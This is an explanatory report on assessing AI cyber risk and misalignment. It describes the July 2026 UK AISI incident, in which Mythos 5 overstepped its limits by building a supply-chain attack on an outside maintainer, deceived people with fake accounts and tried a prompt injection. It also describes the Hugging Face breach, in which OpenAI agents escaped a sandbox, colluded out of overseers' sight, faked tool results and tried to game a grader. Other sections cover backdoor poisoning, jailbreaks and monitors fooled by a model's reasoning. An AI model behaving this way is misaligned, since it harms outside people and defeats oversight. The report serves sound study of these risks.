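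Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A test of how well Mythos writes exploits therefore also shows what Fable could do if its safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail.

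The Zero Energy test ran without OpenAI's filters, so reading its result as a safeguard failure would conflate the model's ability to attack with a weakness in its safeguards. An official who ordered OpenAI to repair the filters because of this result would be relying on a test that didn't involve them. OpenAI tested its safeguards separately and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is therefore both a more capable attacker and harder to misuse. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI said it tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards again between the version UK AISI tested and the public release.

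The reverse mistake is to infer from a high refusal rate that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For an open model, the refusal rate is also a poor guide to the eventual risk, because users can remove the refusals.

### Trials with people

Only a controlled trial estimates both terms of the uplift formula directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model and set both groups the same attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the US research organisation RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, half of whom had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tried to complete three attack chains.

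The models helped less than many people would have expected. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. Most of the trial's estimates of this kind were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the models taught them the basics or kept them motivated.

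Unlike the Zero Energy test, the trial left the safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. The results are therefore useful for judging the product with its safeguards, but they probably understate what the model could do without them. The control group had no AI, so a single model's uplift over its rivals would have been smaller still.

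Newer models soon made that result out of date. RAND's team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using the April 2026 versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real cyber knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people had eight hours and nearly always failed the harder challenges.

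This second experiment had no human participants or control group, so it was not a trial. But if almost nobody could finish the hard challenges in 2025 and anyone who can install the agent can finish them now, a novice's chance of success on these tasks has gone from near zero to near certainty. RAND published the trial in May 2026 and the re-test in June. Trials are slow compared with the release of new models, so a regulator who waits for one will usually get results for models that attackers have already replaced. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that testing only attacks leaves out the help defenders get from AI, and they want future tests to include active defenders.

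Hacking contests offer a larger but weaker comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in one contest, 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have been more skilled to begin with.

### Evidence from real attacks

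Real cases show what attackers choose to do, which no test can. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. It concluded that attackers are using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, and that their attacks are becoming more autonomous. The most dangerous users differed from the rest in which techniques they asked for. Anthropic expects this signal to weaken as such requests become common. It thinks the software that attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack will then matter more, as it did in an espionage campaign the company disrupted in November 2025.

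Anthropic's sample includes only cases with enough detail to study, and it omits attackers the company failed to catch. It also omits people who run open models, because Anthropic sees only its own customers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), for example, mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Most importantly, real cases have no control group. A successful attacker who used a model might have succeeded without it, so the cases establish misuse but can't be used to quantify uplift.

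### How far behind open models are

The best open model is often the most important alternative to a closed model, because no developer can withdraw it. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the gap between open and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch's index of cyber ability, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a smaller average lag in general ability, four months in the first part of 2026.

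Other evidence also shows open models trailing closed ones, though the size of the gap varies. CAISI judged that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the best closed US models. UK AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in later tests. It cautioned that these findings don't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

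A single index also hides large differences between skills. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. By these figures, Mythos 5, a closed model, offered almost no uplift over GLM-5.3 for finding known flaws but a good deal for exploiting them.

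The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long restricting a closed model helps. UK AISI had GPT-6 Astra by late September 2026, so an open model with similar cyber scores would arrive around spring 2027 if the lag held. Defenders could use those months to patch their systems. After that, keeping the closed model from criminals would achieve much less.

### Why finding a flaw helps both sides

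Attackers and defenders often make the same requests. Someone who tests a bank's defences for the bank tries to break in just as a thief would. But the bank has agreed to the test, and a model usually can't verify that from the request.

Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four categories by how much each helps attackers compared with defenders. It published the scheme for Claude Fable 5, whose filters enforce it.

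| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing defences by attacking them, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
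| Benign | Writing secure code, fixing known flaws, installing updates, analysing logs or malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it blocks those techniques because attackers could do so much harm with them. It also sets the filters to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe, so some honest programmers get refusals.

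Finding flaws appears in two rows because its category depends on uplift. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find is in the high-risk row, but it moves to the low-risk row once other widely available models can find it too. The rule has already loosened in practice, as Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A month earlier, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, which by Anthropic's reasoning would make blocking such searches less useful.

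Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from the discovery and responsible disclosure of flaws. A flaw report shows the maintainer exactly what to fix, and the fix protects every user who installs it. But the report and the fix also show attackers where to look. For example, Mozilla used Mythos to find hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but the browser's source code is public, so a repair can be visible there before the updated browser reaches users. An attacker can compare the code before and after the repair to work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 did this and produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have needed to click only once.

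Which side gains more therefore depends partly on how fast fixes reach users. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now and may keep it for some time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is a little more hopeful about "Black October", the nickname for a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in autumn 2026. The teams that respond to such flaws were strained, but Lambert takes the strain as a sign that they were fixing them.

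## Models that cannot be trusted: misalignment and sabotage

A model can also do harm when nobody is attacking or misusing it. It may reach an assigned goal by forbidden means, deceive the people who oversee it, or undermine its own work. These failures are harder to classify than a break-in because the same damage can have a harmless or a worrying cause.

### Error, overreach and sabotage

The coding assistant might have removed the payments company's password check because it mistook the check for redundant code, which would be an error. It might instead have recognised the check as a safeguard and removed it anyway to make the page faster. That would be overreach, which means pursuing an assigned task by means the user would not have allowed. Or it might have removed the check to weaken the product and hidden this aim from the programmer, which would be sabotage.

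UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". By that definition, an overreaching model is misaligned even though it is trying to do its job. The company could rerun the task many times under different conditions to tell the three explanations apart.

| Explanation | What the reruns would tend to show |
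|---|---|
| Error | The model drops the check now and then, makes other mistakes that don't speed up the page, and restores the check when somebody points it out |
| Overreach | The model drops the check mainly when it can't reach the required speed in any other way |
| Sabotage | The model drops the check mainly when a review of the code seems unlikely, and leaves the change out of its report |

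AI models have also overreached outside tests. Anthropic cites an autonomous agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

There is much less evidence of covert sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for research sabotage and found none. UK AISI later found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not sabotage safety research of their own accord either. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

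### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of overreach comes from UK AISI's cyber tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers switched off the developers' cyber filters, as they usually do in capability tests, and gave the agents internet access to download tools. They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

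In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, so the task looked impossible by permitted means. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions.

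In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted routes and failed. It then inferred that the target system downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and searched there for projects that looked related. It chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used the anonymity network Tor and proxy services to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code) containing malicious code. It also emailed the maintainer to urge them to approve the change. The model was attempting a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code reaches victims through software they already trust.

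A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 responded by posting reassurances from fake accounts. It called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, considered starting again under another identity, and tried a prompt injection against other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer never approved the change. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

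UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions. In the eight less serious runs, the model's actions included publishing a fake payment page to spread malware and trying to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

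The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and the institute attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task, which makes this a case of overreach. Tighter limits on what the agents could reach would have protected the maintainer regardless of the model's aims.

### Replaying the decision

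Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model had honestly mistaken them for characters, better information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI by replaying the run from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code.

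During long tasks, an agent can't keep its whole history in view, so it periodically condenses the record into a summary and continues from that. For the replay, the researchers rewrote this summary. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was live. In one set of runs, they let the model resume work for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access generated made-up results for its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

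With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That instruction was in the model's own summary, and the model might have obeyed it more reliably if it had come from the user or the developer, as such instructions normally do.

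The experiment increased the number of clarifications from 0 to 16 over nine levels, with 25 runs at each level and the clarifications combined at random. It therefore shows how much evidence it took to change the model's answers, but not which fact mattered most. The count of attacks also includes runs in which the model prepared an attack but did not carry it out.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

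Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such a file. The model also argued circularly that the exercise must be solvable, so the attack must be part of it. Sometimes it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although 2026 was the actual year. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model gave more of these reasons as the attack went on, yet in 18 of 25 runs, another model that reviewed the new evidence judged that it counted against that conclusion.

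Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They considered whether Mythos 5 was simply bad at weighing evidence, but less capable Anthropic models made fewer such mistakes, and random mistakes would not all favour the same conclusion. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

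### Auditing many models

A replay explains one incident but can't show how common the behaviour is. Testers measure that with a behavioural audit, in which they give models many realistic tasks and count how often the models misbehave. UK AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faced a hacking challenge after several failed attempts. It ran them in Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to simulate another's environment, and recorded how far each model went, from researching an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

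| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
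| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows different reasons for the two zeros. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack seemed impractical. A more capable model that decided on the same basis as GPT-5.5 might go ahead. Opus 4.8's score may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

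OpenAI's models became more likely to attack from one version to the next. UK AISI had already reported this increase in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), after testing the model before its release. Järviniemi and colleagues cite real incidents at Meta and Google, as well as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Audit results depend heavily on the scenario. In a hacking exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs in Anthropic's tests, compared with 1% or less in the final stage of UK AISI's tests. These figures are useful for comparing models within the same test, but they don't measure how likely a model is to misbehave in real work.

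### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic and UK AISI both published analyses of the July incident on 23 October 2026. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Anthropic judged that the model strayed somewhat less from the task in the July run, because it had tried permitted methods first.

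The PyPI incident went further in that the attack worked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security vendor's database. The incident was one of four that Anthropic assessed in September, all of which began when a misconfigured test left models connected to the internet. Anthropic had first called three of them closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later admitted relying too much on what the models said they believed.

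Anthropic's revised diagnosis was biased reasoning, much like UK AISI's motivated reasoning, together with recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, which again indicates overreach. It could also say that the models in those four cases had not tried to hide their actions or cooperate with other agents. The July incident included an attempt to disguise earlier activity and an offer of cooperation, which makes it more worrying as a sign of what models will do, even though it caused less damage.

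UK AISI and Anthropic shared their findings while they worked, so their agreement is not entirely independent. UK AISI is giving its transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

### Looking past what the model says

Investigators usually start with the model's written reasoning, but the PyPI case shows why they need other evidence too. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during the attack, one at a time. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, so something about the ongoing task must have distorted its judgement. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

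Researchers can also use interpretability methods, which examine the numerical activity inside a model while it works and try to link patterns in that activity to particular ideas. If a model writes "this is a simulation" while its internal activity suggests doubt, the statement is less credible. In the PyPI case, the results weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. These results are useful supporting evidence, but they are too weak to settle what the model "knew".

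Biased reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that the attack had no real consequences. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

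A developer can combine such evidence in a risk report, which estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do, including through its work inside the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) sets out specific ways Mythos Preview could cause harm. It then examines how the company uses the model, what might have gone wrong in training, and whether the model has the abilities it would need, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without leaving a readable trace. A security audit would instead examine how an outsider could get in.

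The report calls Mythos Preview Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time. It also concludes that the risk of serious harm was "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Both findings can be true because a more capable model that works with less supervision can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring and security processes, which an outsider could hardly have found. But a company benefits from reassuring conclusions about its own models, so these reports need outside scrutiny. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report in November.

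### Why a pass is weak evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests try to establish what it will do when it has the opportunity. UK AISI calls alignment testing a significantly harder scientific problem. A model that solves a hacking challenge has shown that it can, but good behaviour in an alignment test doesn't establish how a model will behave elsewhere, especially if it recognised the test.

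The effect can be large. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in real use. Then:

observed misconduct = real misconduct × share of tests the model does not recognise

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see misconduct in 1% of runs. A much safer model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and cannot recognise tests would get the same score.

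This uncertainty makes the improvement in Anthropic's newer models hard to interpret. In UK AISI's audit, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked. The later Anthropic models raised the possibility unprompted far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attacks came from better alignment and how much from models suspecting a test. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation.

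Recognition can also make a model behave worse in tests than in real use. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake, but doesn't realise that testers are judging its conduct, may take risks it would avoid with real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in real use. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a weak reason to discount misconduct, because models also express this belief in real settings. Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation.

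Even a model that never recognises a test can pass because the testers did not think of the situation in which it would misbehave. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### Models as insiders

If tests can't establish that a model is safe, an organisation can treat it as it treats an employee with access to secrets. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose this approach for the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. American security policy defines insider risk as harm that someone does with authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly". Because the definition doesn't require malice, it covers error, overreach and sabotage. An agency could therefore suspend a model's access without first determining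 which had occurred.

Models already run on classified US networks, and GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. But most insider-risk rules refer to a "person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that still work if the model evades the tests and monitoring. They concede that misconduct in contrived tests doesn't prove that a model will behave the same way in use.

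They also call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one posed by human staff, which overstates the similarity. Employers can check a person's past conduct, debts and loyalties, and the threat of prison deters some of those who pass. A model has no comparable personal history and can't be imprisoned. On the other hand, UK AISI returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it acted and replayed that moment more than 200 times with different information. Investigators can't do that with an employee who has committed a crime.

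A fault from training also differs from one official's disloyalty in scale, because it is present in every copy of the model. An agency that uses one copy to check another's work may find that both produce the same excuse. Insider-risk programmes mainly protect the organisation and its secrets, but the most serious attack in July targeted a volunteer programmer outside UK AISI. A programme for AI agents would therefore also have to monitor what they do to people outside the organisation.

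## Failures that pass from one meaning to another

One kind of failure can lead to another. An attacker may jailbreak a model to use it against somebody else, or tamper with its training so that it later does harm unprompted. Such an incident may need several remedies, because fixing one failure often leaves the others in place.

### A deceived model used for espionage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful succeeded.

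Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the operators first had to deceive it. They claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. At this stage Claude was a target, and the deception was a jailbreak. Claude then became an attack tool. It looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose whom to attack and approved the main steps.

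That percentage measures how the work was divided, not how much uplift Claude provided. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. This slowed the spies down, though the same fault would annoy an honest customer.

Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and improved its detection of such campaigns. The bans did not repair the systems the group had broken into. The group also relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, which it could combine with an open model.

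### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an outsider plants material in the text a developer will use to train a model. The aim may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The model is a target during training, and afterwards it is untrustworthy because it can harm a user who has done nothing unusual.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were not. The researchers trained 72 models, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training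 text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the finding doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

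In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could issue a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

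The more effective of the backdoor's two triggers was ordinary text that a victim's own request might contain, so the attacker would not have to act once the model was in use. With this trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. With the other trigger, a rare string that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests. An alignment audit would probably miss the backdoor too, unless the testers happened to include the trigger.

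The two studies used very different amounts of poison. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the poisoned 0.1% of the text in the follow-up contained 100 million. But Hu and colleagues report that about 500,000 tokens of poison were enough for the backdoor to work at least occasionally in their largest model.

Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a later round of clean training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used the same method on their own backdoor, with data from the same public collection, and it had little effect. The results may differ because the backdoor in the first study undermined refusals, which the later training directly reinforces. Developers therefore can't count on clean training to undo poisoning they don't know about.

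### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model, but the company thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Either would have made this a case of a model used as an attack tool. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

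The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal download service. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

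An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's technical report and the other accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the download service during training, then used the service to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
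| 26 June to 6 July | Took administrator control of the service and overloaded it | OpenAI received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue. It took the service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it |
| 7 to 10 July | Set up a new message board, regained internet access, took over an outside application and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
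| 11 to 13 July | Used unknown flaws in Hugging Face's data processing to run commands on 41 production servers, and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It found the link to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July |

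The damage was small for such deep access. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

Safeguards against misuse also hindered the defence. When Hugging Face gave records of the attack to closed models for analysis, the models' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

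OpenAI's first statement and Hugging Face's later timeline both describe an attempt to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a different motive. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they obtained a flag, and most attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

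The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board, which it took as permission. It had treated a stranger's message as an order, the same weakness that prompt injection exploits.

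The record is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and they acknowledge that it may have made mistakes or misled them.

### Three readings of the breach

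The breach can be read as a capability result, because the agents found unknown flaws in real systems and combined them to get further than any single flaw would have allowed. OpenAI took this to imply that abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". But hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, and some had budgets that let them run for days, so the breach doesn't show what one agent could do or how much it would help a criminal. On this reading, the next steps are to measure uplift with realistic budgets and get the flaws patched. Hugging Face closed the flaws used to enter its systems, and OpenAI reported those in the download service to JFrog, which makes the service.

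The breach can also be read as misalignment. The instructions told each agent to use one specific flaw in one program. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Other models showed signs of the problem too. The day before OpenAI admitted its role, it described another unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Later in July, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in UK AISI's test. On this reading, the remedy is to retrain the model and audit related ones. OpenAI has withdrawn the research model and now wants training to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken.

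On the third reading, OpenAI ran a badly secured test. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, says that such testing was normal but that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world entirely. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test was neither well isolated nor well monitored. OpenAI later conceded much of this. Its monitors were not running on these tests, though it says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. On this reading, the remedy is stronger isolation, working monitors and someone with clear authority to stop a test, and the question of blame moves from the model to the company. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and asks why nobody is prosecuting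 OpenAI.

Experts disagreed about the word "rogue", which many headlines used. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it because the agent had been given a task and had cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals. Stokel-Walker published these views in July, before the detailed reports came out. Hobbhahn's description fits the later evidence better, because that evidence supports Woodward's point that the agents were not rebelling but not his claim that the model simply did what it was asked.

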